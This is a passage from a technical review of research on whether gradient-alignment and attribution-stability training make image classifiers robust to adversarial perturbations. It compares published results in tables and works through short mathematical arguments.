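The relevant comparison in the two-by-two test is between "alignment only" and "neither". All four kinds of alignment made an undefended network substantially robust to L2 attacks, and alignment with the diffusion targets came within about five points of L2 adversarial training. If training on input gradients counts as training for interpretability, then interpretability and robustness are not independent goals for this network and dataset.

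The gain against L∞ attacks was much smaller. Ganz and colleagues suggest this is because the cosine measures angles in the same geometry as the L2 norm. For comparison, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has a robust accuracy of 73.71% against L∞ attacks and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. That model is much larger, and its developers trained it on 300 million additional synthetic images.

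A toy experiment suggests how alignment might protect a network. Ganz and colleagues placed 6,000 points along a straight line in the plane, in six clusters that alternated between two classes. With ordinary training, a small network classified every test point correctly, but its decision boundary ran very close to the line. A PGD attack could move points across the boundary by shifting them slightly off the line, and it reduced accuracy to 0%. When the same network was trained with nearest-neighbour targets, its boundary was much further from the points and it kept 75.5% accuracy under the same attack. The ordinary network's boundary resembles the tilted boundary that Kim and colleagues described, but here gradient alignment corrected it without adversarial examples.

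Ganz and colleagues also trained classifiers on diffusion targets with different values of λ. As λ rose, large PGD changes produced more recognisable features of the target class, and robust accuracy increased. This dose-response pattern makes a chance result unlikely. But a larger λ strengthens every effect of the loss, including any smoothing of the network, so the sweep cannot isolate the effect of readable gradients.

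### Other networks, datasets and attacks

The effect also appeared with other architectures and datasets. The vision transformer in the table below divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate. STL has only 5,000 training images, each 96 by 96 pixels. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 200. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy against L2 attacks.

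| Network and dataset | Ordinary | Class mean | Diffusion scores | Adversarial, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 80.5% / 0.9% | 79.0% / 13.7% | 85.8% / 61.0% | 72.8% / 43.0% |
| ResNet-18, STL | 82.6% / 0% | 70.7% / 58.9% | 74.8% / 66.0% | 55.0% / 46.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 74.4% / 0% | 58.9% / 19.9% | 55.9% / 29.3% | 58.1% / 30.5% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 61.2% / 2.4% | 50.0% / 19.2% | 57.4% / 25.2% | – |

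On the vision transformer and on STL, aligning gradients to diffusion scores beat adversarial training on both measures. On the transformer, it also gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training. Ganz and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, since the network is flexible enough to overfit a small dataset and the extra loss reduces overfitting.

Adversarial training also tends to perform poorly in these settings. It needs more data than ordinary training, and it works badly on vision transformers that start from random weights. The STL result therefore shows that alignment can work well with little data, but not that it would beat a well-tuned adversarial method. The STL attack was also relatively weak. An L2 limit of 0.5, spread evenly over the 27,648 values of an STL image, changes each value by only 0.003, compared with 0.009 on CIFAR-10.

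The aligned networks were fairly robust to attacks that the adversarially trained ones had not been trained on. When the L2 limit on CIFAR-10 doubled to 1, the ResNet-18 aligned to diffusion scores kept 30.43% accuracy, against 18.81% for the network trained on L2 attacks of size 0.5. It also did better on five of seven further attacks, which included blurring and loss of contrast. Adversarial training at the larger limit would presumably reverse the first result but lower clean accuracy. But when the L∞ limit doubled to 16/255, the aligned network's accuracy fell to 1.92%, below the 8.02% of the network trained on L∞ attacks.

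### The cost in clean accuracy

Aligning a ResNet-18's gradients to diffusion scores lowered its clean accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for L2 adversarial training and 11 for L∞ adversarial training. The L∞-trained network did better than the aligned one on all three measures.

Lower accuracy does not by itself explain the robustness. In the same series of experiments, an ordinary MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions or attention, had a clean accuracy of only 72.05% and a robust accuracy of 0.50%. Alignment to diffusion scores lowered its clean accuracy to 63.04% and raised its robust accuracy to 35.97%.

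The loss of clean accuracy does, however, explain why the aligned ResNet-18 had lower robust accuracy than the network trained with L2 adversarial training. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network also classifies the clean version correctly. Both networks kept about 70% of their correct answers under the L2 attack, but the aligned network had fewer correct answers before the attack.

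The method's one practical advantage is that it trained about twice as fast as adversarial training with seven steps of PGD, not counting the several hours needed to train the diffusion model.

### Does the target need to look like anything?

The hardest result for the perceptual explanation to account for is how well one arbitrary image per class worked as a target. Moving an image of a dog towards one particular photograph of a horse, background included, is a poor way to make it look like a horse. Yet on ResNet-18 these single-image targets gave 46.63% robust accuracy against L2 attacks, more than four fifths of what the diffusion targets achieved. Against L∞ attacks they gave just over half as much.

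The three simple targets used the same loss weight on ResNet-18, so their results are comparable. Robustness did not clearly increase with how sensible the target looked. The nearest neighbour was the least effective, although it is the only one that adapts to the image. The class mean, which is a blur, did slightly better than a single photograph against L2 attacks and slightly worse against L∞ attacks.

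A short calculation suggests another explanation. Suppose the gradient of every class score points exactly from x to a fixed image rₖ. One score with this property is

fₖ(x) = −½ ‖x − rₖ‖²

because its gradient is rₖ − x. A classifier with these scores picks the class whose representative is closest. The gap between the scores of two classes a and b is then

fₐ(x) − f_b(x) = (rₐ − r_b) · x + constant

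This gap is linear in x, so its gradient is the same at every image. The one-image loss therefore trains the network towards a very smooth classifier, while the ordinary classification loss trains it towards a more accurate one. The calculation doesn't depend on rₖ being a picture of anything, so random noise would have the same smoothing effect. A nearest-neighbour target changes abruptly whenever a different training image becomes the closest, which would make it less smooth and could explain its weaker result.

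None of the four sources is a perceptually meaningless control of this kind. A useful experiment would use a fixed noise image as each class's representative and train with the same λ. If robust accuracy stayed near 46%, perceptual quality would have contributed little to the one-image result.

The diffusion targets did better, especially on the vision transformer, where they gave 61.02% accuracy against L2 attacks, compared with 15.47% for a single image. But their penalty weight λ was also larger, at 3 versus 0.1 on the vision transformer and 1.5 versus 0.2 on ResNet-18. Ganz and colleagues chose the best weight for each source and concluded that better targets call for larger weights. This is plausible, since a heavy penalty for deviating from a poor target should damage accuracy. Because the weights differed, though, the comparison cannot separate the quality of the target from the strength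 of the penalty. A sweep over λ for every source would do so.

### A related test on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) ran the closest thing to an independent replication in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They noted that the benefit found by Ganz and colleagues was small on Tiny ImageNet, and tried a simpler target on the full ImageNet dataset. They aligned the class gradient, again with a cosine loss, to a map of the image's edges. The map adds the squared horizontal and vertical rates of brightness change, so its values are large at outlines and close to zero in flat areas.

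Under AutoAttack at an L∞ limit of 4/255, the aligned vision transformer had a robust accuracy of 35.02%, compared with 0% for ordinary training and 56.16% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy fell from 84.19% to 76.80%, about the same as with adversarial training. A different research group has therefore found the effect on large photographs, although with a different target.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues regard this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity causes robustness, but their target supports a narrower conclusion. The edge map of a photograph is the same whether the class is "dog" or "lorry", so it contains no information about how to turn one into the other. A gradient trained to match it looks like the input image but is not perceptually aligned in Ganz and colleagues' sense. Like the single arbitrary image, the edge map can provide robustness without describing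 the class.

The results also depended on the details of the loss. When the researchers aligned the absolute values of the gradient to the edges, training produced an edge-like map, but the network was not robust. The gradient's sign flipped rapidly between neighbouring pixels, which the absolute values concealed. When they aligned the loss gradient instead of the class gradient, training did not converge.

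Even in the successful version, aligning the class gradients with the edges only partly aligned the loss gradient, which many attacks follow. The map of class gradients had a correlation of 0.61 with the edges, slightly higher than the 0.56 in the adversarially trained network. For the loss gradient, the correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.57 in the adversarially trained network. This may partly explain why the edge-aligned network was less robust.

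Later work still cites the original result as evidence that aligned gradients make a classifier robust, as well as the reverse. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) does so without repeating the experiment, and points to a possible privacy risk. A model inversion attack uses a trained classifier to reconstruct images like those in its training data. The paper reports that more robust classifiers generally gave the attacker gradients with more recognisable structure, and that robustness predicted how much the attack could reveal. A developer who trains a face-recognition system to have readable gradients might therefore make it easier to recover faces from the training data.

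### Gradients copied from a robust teacher

An earlier experiment took its target gradients from a network that was already robust. Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, called the method input gradient adversarial matching. It involves three networks:

1. The teacher has undergone adversarial training on another dataset, such as Tiny ImageNet. The researchers replace its last layer, train only that layer on clean CIFAR-10 images, and then freeze the whole network.
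2. The student trains on clean CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the training program computes the loss gradients of the teacher and the student.
3. A discriminator learns to tell the teacher's gradients from the student's. The student learns to classify the images and to fool the discriminator. A further penalty on the squared difference between the two gradients pulls them together image by image.

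The student trains without adversarial examples, and its architecture can differ from the teacher's. The researchers attacked the resulting networks with PGD, varying the number of steps and limiting the L∞ norm of the perturbation to 8/255.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Student of Tiny ImageNet teacher, plain resizing | 88.7% | 52.5% | 45.1% | 43.0% |
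| Student of Tiny ImageNet teacher, learned resizing | 93.2% | 58.8% | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Student of MNIST teacher | 93.6% | 63.6% | 43.5% | – |
| Adversarially trained | 87.3% | 55.5% | 45.9% | 45.3% |

Under a 100-step attack, the best student's accuracy was within about two percentage points of that of an adversarially trained model, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher. On CIFAR-100, a student trained with a CIFAR-10 teacher had 21.7% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 23.5% for adversarial training.

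The MNIST result is harder to interpret. Under 20 steps of PGD, the student classified 43.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while a version of its MNIST teacher adapted to CIFAR-10 classified only 0.12% correctly, and only 33.4% without an attack. This could mean that gradients carry a general kind of robustness from handwritten digits to photographs. But the student's accuracy was still falling quickly, down from 56.9% at ten steps, and a longer attack might find adversarial examples that this one missed.

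Chan and colleagues explain the transfer with the inequality from Etmann and colleagues, in which alignment and a bias term set an upper limit on estimated robustness. If the student's gradients match the teacher's, the student has the same high limit as the teacher. However, a network's robustness can be well below its limit. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and rely on their experiments to show that transfer occurs.

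The teacher's adversarial training is the main problem with using this experiment to judge whether interpretability and robustness are independent. The student can copy any property that this training gave the teacher's gradients, and minimizing the squared difference explicitly trains it to match their size as well as their direction. Ganz and colleagues set such methods aside because they depend on earlier adversarial training. The experiment shows that a network can acquire robustness from gradients on clean images, but it doesn't show that those gradients help because people can read them.

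This objection also applies, less strongly, to the diffusion targets. A diffusion model trains on noisy images, and the target derived from it approximates the gradient of an ideal classifier for such images. The diffusion model may therefore act as a noise-robust teacher, much like the smoothed networks of Kaur and colleagues, even though it was not trained on adversarial examples. The single-image, class-mean and nearest-neighbour targets involve no such teacher, so their smaller gains are less confounded evidence that aligned gradients make a classifier robust.

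### Alignment with human importance maps

The targets so far all come from images or other networks. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) used human judgements instead. Their training method, the neural harmonizer, uses the ClickMe dataset, for which participants marked the parts of nearly 200,000 ImageNet pictures that helped them recognise the object. They tended to mark the faces of animals and the wheels of cars.

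The harmonizer shrinks the network's gradient map and the human map to several resolutions. At each resolution, it rescales both maps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, sets negative values to zero and penalises the squared difference. The rescaling removes the gradient's overall size. The human map also has no signs, so the harmonizer is closer to location alignment than direction alignment.

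The researchers measured robustness by perturbation tolerance, the average L2 length of the smallest change that makes the network give a wrong answer. They attacked each of 1,000 images with three steps of PGD, repeating the attack at different size limits to find the smallest one that worked. A harmonized ResNet-50 had a tolerance of 14.69, against 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, but the harmonized network was 14% more accurate on ImageNet.

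The harmonized network thus reached about 61% of the adversarially trained network's tolerance while keeping normal accuracy. This does not show how much harmonization contributed, because the network would have had some of its 14.69 tolerance without it. The paper plots the change from the unharmonized ResNet-50 as an arrow and gives no number for the starting point. Linsley and colleagues trained matched controls, using the same recipe without the full alignment loss, for four other architectures but not for ResNet-50.

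Perturbation tolerance also differs from robust accuracy. Suppose it takes changes of length 1, 1 and 43 to make one network misclassify three images, and changes of length 14 to make another misclassify each of them. The first network has the higher average tolerance, 15 against 14, but an attacker limited to changes of length 10 can fool it on two images and the second on none. The result for the harmonized ResNet-50 therefore cannot be compared with the AutoAttack percentages. Three steps of PGD may also overstate tolerance by missing smaller changes that cause misclassification.

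The same study measured 283 networks and found that alignment often fell as tolerance rose. More accurate networks were more tolerant, with a rank correlation of 0.70, but successful attacks on them matched the human maps less well, with a correlation of −0.53. The most accurate network was about as tolerant as the adversarially trained ones, yet the attacks on it mainly changed the background. At least by this test, a network can evidently become more tolerant without becoming more human-like. Hoak and colleagues used other measures of alignment and found a weak relationship between alignment and tolerance across existing models.

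Harmonized networks broke this pattern. They were relatively tolerant, and successful attacks on them changed the features that people use, such as a monkey's face. Linsley and colleagues argue that this is a kind of protection, since a person is more likely to notice such a change or be misled by it too. That is a different goal from keeping the network's answer correct, because an attack that visibly distorts the monkey's face still defeats an automated system if nobody is looking at the picture.

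Even with strong alignment, accuracy fell only slightly. For MaxViT Tiny, a small transformer-based network, raising the alignment weight from 1 to 10 increased agreement with human maps from 45.3% to 59.0% and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 78.6% to 78.1%. By contrast, alignment to diffusion scores lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 15 points. The harmonizer constrains the gradient much less, since the gradient only has to match a single map of important regions, whereas the loss of Ganz and colleagues specifies a direction for every class.

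*Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 version of the study by Feng, Linsley and colleagues, again compared adversarial training with harmonization. Both methods significantly increased tolerance and brought successful attacks closer to human visual features, but only the harmonized networks kept their ImageNet accuracy.

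## The view that stable attributions are what link the two

The alignment losses of Ganz, Linsley and their colleagues compare a network's attribution map with an outside reference. Other researchers instead train the network to keep its map stable under small perturbations. They argue that this stability protects the network's answer, whether or not the map looks right to a person.

### Why a successful attack must change the maps

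In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues start from completeness, which here means that the attributions for a class add up to its score. Integrated gradients are complete if the baseline image scores about zero. Class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, are also complete. They add up the grids in the last convolutional layer, weighted by the network's own output weights. Plain input gradients are not complete, and neither is Grad-CAM once its final ReLU has removed the negative evidence.

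Suppose an attack turns image x into x′ and changes the answer from the correct class y to a wrong class z. Each class has a score f and a map A.

1. The score for y falls by f_y(x) − f_y(x′). Because the map adds up to the score, the absolute changes in the map for y must total at least this much.
2. In the same way, the map for z must change by at least f_z(x′) − f_z(x).
3. Together, the two maps change by at least [f_y(x) − f_z(x)] + [f_z(x′) − f_y(x′)].
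4. The second bracket cannot be negative, because z now scores at least as high as y. The total change is therefore at least f_y(x) − f_z(x), the margin by which the correct class led on the clean image.

Averaged over the two maps, this gives

½ (‖A_y(x) − A_y(x′)‖₁ + ‖A_z(x) − A_z(x′)‖₁) ≥ ½ (f_y(x) − f_z(x))

where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The right-hand side depends only on the clean image, so an attacker cannot lower it by finding a cleverer perturbation. If no permitted perturbation changes the maps by that much, no attack can succeed.

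For example, take an image with three regions. The map for "dog" is (4, 2, 0), which adds up to a score of 6, and the map for "cat" is (0, 1, 1), which adds up to 2. The margin is 4, so the average change must be at least 2. The table shows three ways to make "cat" win by 0.1.

| Attack | Dog score | Cat score | Least change in dog map | Least change in cat map | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
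| Lower the dog score | 1.9 | 2 | 4.1 | 0 | 2.05 |
| Raise the cat score | 6 | 6.1 | 0 | 4.1 | 2.05 |
| Do both | 4 | 4.1 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.05 |

Someone who inspects only the dog map would notice nothing in the second row. Earlier studies found it easy to fool a classifier while leaving its map intact, probably because they measured the change for only one class. Boopathy and colleagues built an attack designed to change the classifier's answer while disturbing the maps as little as possible. On CIFAR-10, as the attack's size limit grew, the change in the correct class's map shrank about three times as fast, in relative terms, as the change averaged over both classes.

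The proof requires only that the map satisfy completeness. The inequality would hold even for a method that divided the score equally among all the pixels, which would explain nothing to a person. Keeping a complete map stable also keeps the score stable, so the protection may come from the stable score alone. A stable score does not guarantee a stable map. For example, a dog map that changes from (4, 2, 0) to (0, 2, 4) has moved by 8 without affecting the score.

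The size of the change in the attribution maps also matters only relative to the margin. Dividing every score by 100 would make the maps change 100 times less, but it would shrink the margin by the same factor, so the network would be just as easy to attack. A stability penalty therefore needs to be combined with a classification loss that keeps the margin large.

### Training on the maps of both classes

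Boopathy and colleagues turned the inequality into a defence:

L_total = L_class(x) + γ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(x, x + δ)

Here D is the average change in the class activation maps. The defender does not know which wrong class an attacker will aim for, so D weights each wrong class by the probability the network gives it on the perturbed image. The classification loss uses only clean images, and nothing directly penalises a wrong answer on a perturbed one.

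The defence still runs projected gradient descent (PGD) on every training batch. One version searches for the perturbation that most changes the attribution maps. Another searches for the perturbation that most raises the classification loss, then penalises the change in the maps. Both are therefore closely related to adversarial training.

The table gives accuracy on 200 test images under a 200-step PGD attack. Training used an L∞ limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so the larger limits test attacks stronger than those used in training.

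| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.4 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 76.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial | 98.0% | 89.0% | 0% | 72.0% | 17.0% | 8.5% |
| Stable map for the correct class only | 97.5% | 12.5% | 8.0% | 68.5% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Stable maps for both, attack on the maps | 95.0% | 79.0% | 14.0% | 73.5% | 27.0% | 21.0% |
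| Stable maps for both, attack on the answer | 95.0% | 84.5% | 38.5% | 69.0% | 29.0% | 22.0% |

Stabilising the correct class's map alone gave little protection, as the proof would suggest. Stabilising both maps gave robust accuracy close to that of adversarial training on MNIST and higher on CIFAR-10. As the weight γ increased, robust accuracy on MNIST stopped rising at γ = 0.01, but clean accuracy kept falling.

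The CIFAR-10 advantage is less impressive than it looks because the adversarially trained network did far worse than the one Mądry and colleagues trained, which was much wider and faced a shorter attack. Each figure is based on only 200 images, so its standard error is up to about 3.5 percentage points. The undefended network's accuracy stayed at 6.0% as the limit grew, which suggests that PGD got stuck on some images and that a stronger attack would lower several of these figures.

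On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, the stability-trained network kept 57.0% accuracy at a limit of 2/255, compared with 45.5% for the adversarially trained one. But both networks were trained with a limit below 1/255, and stability training lowered clean accuracy to 66.0%, compared with 79.0% for adversarial training.

### Integrated gradients as a regulariser

In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues had already used integrated gradients to train for stable attributions. They attribute the change in the loss rather than the class score, and use the clean image x as the baseline. The map IG(x, x′) then shows how much each pixel contributed to the rise in loss when x is perturbed to x′. By completeness, its entries add up to L(x′) − L(x).

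This gives an exact connection with adversarial training. If the penalty is the plain sum of the map's entries, with a weight of 1, the objective becomes

L(x) + max [L(x′) − L(x)] = max L(x′)

which is the inner part of the min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues solve. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) likewise treats stable attributions as an extension of robust prediction. But the plain sum lets changes cancel. If one pixel contributes +5 and another −5, the sum is 0 although the map has changed a good deal.

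Chen and colleagues therefore sum absolute values. Their IG-NORM objective adds this penalty to the clean loss, while IG-SUM-NORM adds it to the adversarial loss. They prove that the absolute and plain sums lead to the same objective for a single-layer network under an L∞ limit, though the two can differ in deeper networks. In the single-layer case, the worst perturbation moves every pixel in the direction that increases the loss, so no terms cancel.

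The next table compares robust accuracy with overlap, the share of the most important pixels that stay the same when an attack alters the attribution map without changing the model's answer. GTSRB contains German traffic signs, and Flower contains 17 kinds of flower. Each cell gives robust accuracy, then overlap.

| Training | MNIST | GTSRB | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% / 46.6% | 21.1% / 54.2% | 0% / 8.1% |
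| Adversarial | 92.5% / 62.6% | 83.2% / 68.9% | 41.9% / 55.9% |
| IG-NORM | 81.4% / 71.4% | 75.2% / 74.8% | 24.3% / 64.7% |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 88.2% / 72.5% | 77.1% / 74.0% | 47.1% / 66.3% |

Both regularisers made the maps more stable than adversarial training did, but robust accuracy was lower in five of the six comparisons. In the exception, IG-SUM-NORM on Flower, the gain was seven images in a test set of 136. More stability in this sense evidently does not guarantee more robustness.

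IG-NORM looked much weaker when Boopathy and colleagues retrained it on MNIST. Its accuracy was 97.0% after one step of PGD and 90.5% after ten, but 0.5% after 100. Their own defence, with the attack on the maps, fell from 93.5% after one step to 79.0% after 100. IG-SUM-NORM, which includes the adversarial loss, had 88.0% accuracy after 100 steps.

The collapse is odd because Chen and colleagues measured 81.4% accuracy for IG-NORM under a 100-step attack. In theory, the objective with a weight of 1 can also never be lower than the adversarial loss, so making it small should protect the network. The two groups used different networks, and Boopathy and colleagues approximated each integral with five gradients to save time, while Chen and colleagues had used ten in the attack and 50 when updating the weights. Even with more gradients, Chen and colleagues found that the penalty was still between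 10 and 20 at the end of training on MNIST, when the classification loss was about 1. The method may therefore be weak more because the penalty is hard to minimise than because the idea behind it is wrong.

### Stability through resemblance to the image

Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, combined stability with a form of alignment. If the gradient resembles the image at every point within the attack limit, it cannot change much, because the image itself barely changes. With g(x) for the gradient of the correct class's score, the triangle inequality gives

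‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖g(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + ‖g(x) − x‖ + ‖δ‖

The reference is the input image, as in the alignment that Etmann and colleagues studied, so the method needs no human annotations.

The loss itself compares angles, using the distance d = 1 − cosine. It is a triplet loss, which pulls one item towards an anchor and pushes another away. The image is the anchor, the correct class's gradient should be close to it, and the gradient of the highest-scoring wrong class should be far from it:

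L_attr = log(1 + exp(d(correct, image) − d(wrong, image)))

If both gradients are equally far from the image, the loss is 0.69. If the correct class's gradient is at distance 0.4 and the wrong class's is at 1.1, the loss falls to 0.40. For each image, PGD finds the perturbation that maximizes this loss. The network then trains on the perturbed image with both the triplet loss and the classification loss.

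Singh and colleagues compared several losses on CIFAR-10. They measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD at an L∞ limit of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.26% | 0% | 40.25% |
| Adversarial | 87.32% | 44.07% | 69.00% |
| Penalty on the change in the gradient | 91.34% | 15.15% | 74.78% |
| Cosine distance between gradient and image | 89.21% | 35.95% | 91.25% |
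| Triplet loss | 89.84% | 37.58% | 92.90% |

The triplet loss made the maps far more stable than adversarial training did and reduced clean accuracy less, but the network was about six points less robust. On Flower the gap in robustness was much larger, 33.08% against 69.85% for adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 result does not seem to depend on the attack being short, since 500 steps of PGD lowered robust accuracy only to 37.18%.

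Penalising the change in the gradient directly gave only 15.15%, less than half as much as the cosine distance. Resemblance to the image therefore seems to help, although the cosine loss also produced much more stable maps. The classification loss on perturbed images probably contributed to all three results. But robust accuracy rose as the weight on the triplet loss increased to about 0.75, so the attribution term had some effect of its own.

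Both groups also combined stability training with adversarial training, which completes the two-by-two test, with stability in place of alignment. The first three rows show results for the version of Boopathy and colleagues' defence that attacks the maps, using two networks on MNIST.

| Experiment | Neither | Stability only | Adversarial only | Both | Main effect of stability | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
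| Boopathy, MNIST, first network | 0 | 79.0 | 89.0 | 85.5 | +37.8 | −82.5 |
| Boopathy, MNIST, second network | 0 | 39.0 | 53.5 | 69.0 | +27.3 | −23.5 |
| Boopathy, CIFAR-10 | 6.0 | 27.0 | 17.0 | 32.0 | +18.0 | −6.0 |
| Singh, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 37.6 | 44.1 | 52.3 | +22.9 | −29.3 |

The main effect is large in every row, so stability training and robustness are not independent. The interaction is always negative, which makes the two kinds of training partial substitutes. One would expect this if both keep the scores from changing under perturbation.

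### Two measures of stability

The overlap score can miss the kind of change that the completeness argument rules out. Suppose an attack shrinks the dog map from (4, 2, 0) to (1, 0.5, 0). The regions keep the same ranking, but the dog score falls from 6 to 1.5. The cat score is now higher, at 2, so the answer changes to "cat". The overlap score also covers only perturbations that leave the answer unchanged.

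On SVHN, Singh and colleagues found that the ordinary network had a higher overlap than the adversarially trained one (60.43% versus 39.67%) but a lower robust accuracy (0% versus 50.12%). Overlap and similar comparisons of rankings are therefore, on their own, weak evidence of whether an attacker can change the network's answer.

### Stability without a penalty

Recent work has produced stable gradient maps with much less computation. Mehrpanah and colleagues raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Large updates overshoot narrow valleys in the loss, so training can settle only where the loss curves gently as the weights change. Under certain assumptions, they prove that this also limits, on average, how sharply the loss curves as the input changes, so the gradient, and hence the map, changes slowly. The proof covers networks near the end of training and assumes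 that a ratio of signal strength to sensitivity inside the network does not fall as the learning rate rises.

The paper's sensitivity score is 0 if an attack leaves the direction of the map unchanged and 2 if the attack reverses it. For a ResNet-50 trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large learning rate lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised accuracy from 77% to 83%. An explicit penalty achieved about the same results, 0.11 and 84%, but training took roughly four times as long. Adversarial training lowered the score only to 0.21.

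Vision transformers also provide maps made from attention weights, which determine how much each image patch draws on the others. A softmax step ensures that these weights are positive and sum to 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that an attack can move the weights further when they can become more concentrated. With two patches and no weight above 0.6, the largest possible change is from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), a distance of 0.28. If one patch can receive all the attention, the distance can reach 1.41. High learning rates make attention more concentrated, so they can make attention maps less stable even though they steady gradient maps.

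Replacing softmax with attention whose weights need not add up to 1 restored the benefit in experiments. But the result depended heavily on the activation function, and the change prevents developers from reusing pretrained weights.

These findings about the maps do not establish that the networks are harder to fool. The sensitivity score scales every map to the same length, so it discards the changes in size that the completeness argument depends on. One method compared in the paper, replacing the activation functions of an already trained ResNet-50, had a sensitivity of 0.00 but an accuracy of 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

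### A stable map of the wrong region

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) objects that stable attributions do not guarantee that a model uses the right features, so it adds an alignment term. For example, an attribution map could consistently highlight the grass beside a dog instead of the dog. Gali and colleagues' user study suggests that this problem also occurs in practice.

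Chen and colleagues concede that a stable attribution may be wrong, but argue that nobody can trust a model whose attributions are brittle. They also suggest that their training favours features that both predict the class and survive perturbation, and they judged by eye that their maps matched human perception better. Singh and colleagues offer firmer support with a bird-localisation test, at least when training also aligns the gradient with the image. They drew a box around the highlighted region of each gradient map and counted it as correct if it overlapped enough with the bird's true box. The triplet-trained ResNet-50 located the bird in 82.65% of images, compared with 66.73% for adversarial training and 50.2% for ordinary training.

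The objection is weaker for robustness alone. If no permitted change to the pixels can alter the grass-based score enough to change the prediction, the network is robust under that threat model. It will still fail on a photograph of a dog on a beach, but that is not a small perturbation. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) makes the stronger claim that models are harder to manipulate when they rely on features that are both interpretable and stable. The completeness argument supports only the part about stability.

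### What this implies for alignment on clean images

An alignment loss computed only on clean images constrains the map at those images but does not directly constrain it a small step away. Suppose a score has one input and the reference slope at x = 0 is 1. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x − 10 sin²(50x) match that slope exactly, but at x = 0.03 the first score is 0.03 and the second is about −9.9. The alignment loss is the same for both models, although an attacker could easily exploit the second.

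On this view, clean-image alignment should improve robustness only if it also makes the network smoother. That could explain the results of Ganz and colleagues, whose one-image targets push the network towards score gaps that are linear in the input. A location loss like Rao and colleagues' gives less reason to expect smoothing, because the share of attribution inside the box stays the same if the whole map doubles or halves. A researcher could test this explanation by attacking networks trained with and without clean-image alignment and measuring how much the complete, unnormalised maps for both classes change relative to the clean margin. If alignment raised robust accuracy without reducing that relative change, stability could not be the reason.

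## The view that alignment leaves robustness unchanged

The main argument for independence is that a network can use the right part of an image and still rely on something fragile there. On this view, an alignment loss affects which pixels a network relies on, but only adversarial training affects how easily an attacker can change its answer.

### Who makes the claim

Most published statements of this view claim that a model can be interpretable without being robust. *Towards White Box Deep Learning* (2024) accepts some evidence that perceptually aligned gradients bring a form of robustness, but reports an experiment with a model that was interpretable by design and still not robust. One such model is enough to show that interpretability doesn't guarantee robustness, but it doesn't show how adding an alignment loss affects the robustness of an ordinary network.

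The stronger claim is that an alignment loss improves the attribution maps and leaves robust accuracy unchanged. Hardly anyone states this outright. Karkehabadi (2023) comes closest, concluding in *Does Saliency-Based Training bring Robustness for Deep Neural Networks in Image Classification?* that training for clearer maps made networks somewhat easier to attack. The best evidence for no change comes from an experiment in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, although the researchers expected alignment to improve robustness.

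### Strong and faint pixels

A small example shows why the stronger claim is plausible. Suppose an object covers 100 pixels, with mid-grey as zero. In images of one class, 50 pixels are 0.5 and the other 50 are 0.01. In images of the other class, every sign is reversed. The background carries no information. Classifier A averages the 50 strong pixels, classifier B averages the 50 faint ones, and each predicts the class from the sign of its average.

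| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Share of attribution on the object | 100% | 100% |
| Size of the score on a clean image | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| L∞ distance to the decision boundary | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Score after an attack with ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) | 0.469 | −0.021 |
| Robust accuracy | 100% | 0% |

The attacker moves every pixel by ε against the correct class, which lowers both averages by 0.031. That barely affects A but reverses B's prediction. A location loss is the same for both classifiers, because both keep all their attribution on the object. If the strong and faint pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern, a coarse map such as Grad-CAM would also look the same for both.

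The distances in the table follow a general rule. For a linear classifier with no bias term, whose weights all have the correct sign, the L∞ distance to the boundary is

ρ∞(x) = Σᵢ |wᵢ| · |xᵢ| / Σᵢ |wᵢ|

This is the average signal strength, with each pixel counted in proportion to its weight. An alignment loss can change this average only by moving weight between pixels whose signals differ in strength. Moving a network's attribution from faint background texture to a boldly coloured object makes it more robust, while moving it from a bright expanse of sea to a ship's small grey hull makes it less robust. The location loss does not depend on signal strength, so there is no reason to expect robustness to change in the same direction across datasets, though it may rise or fall on any particular one.

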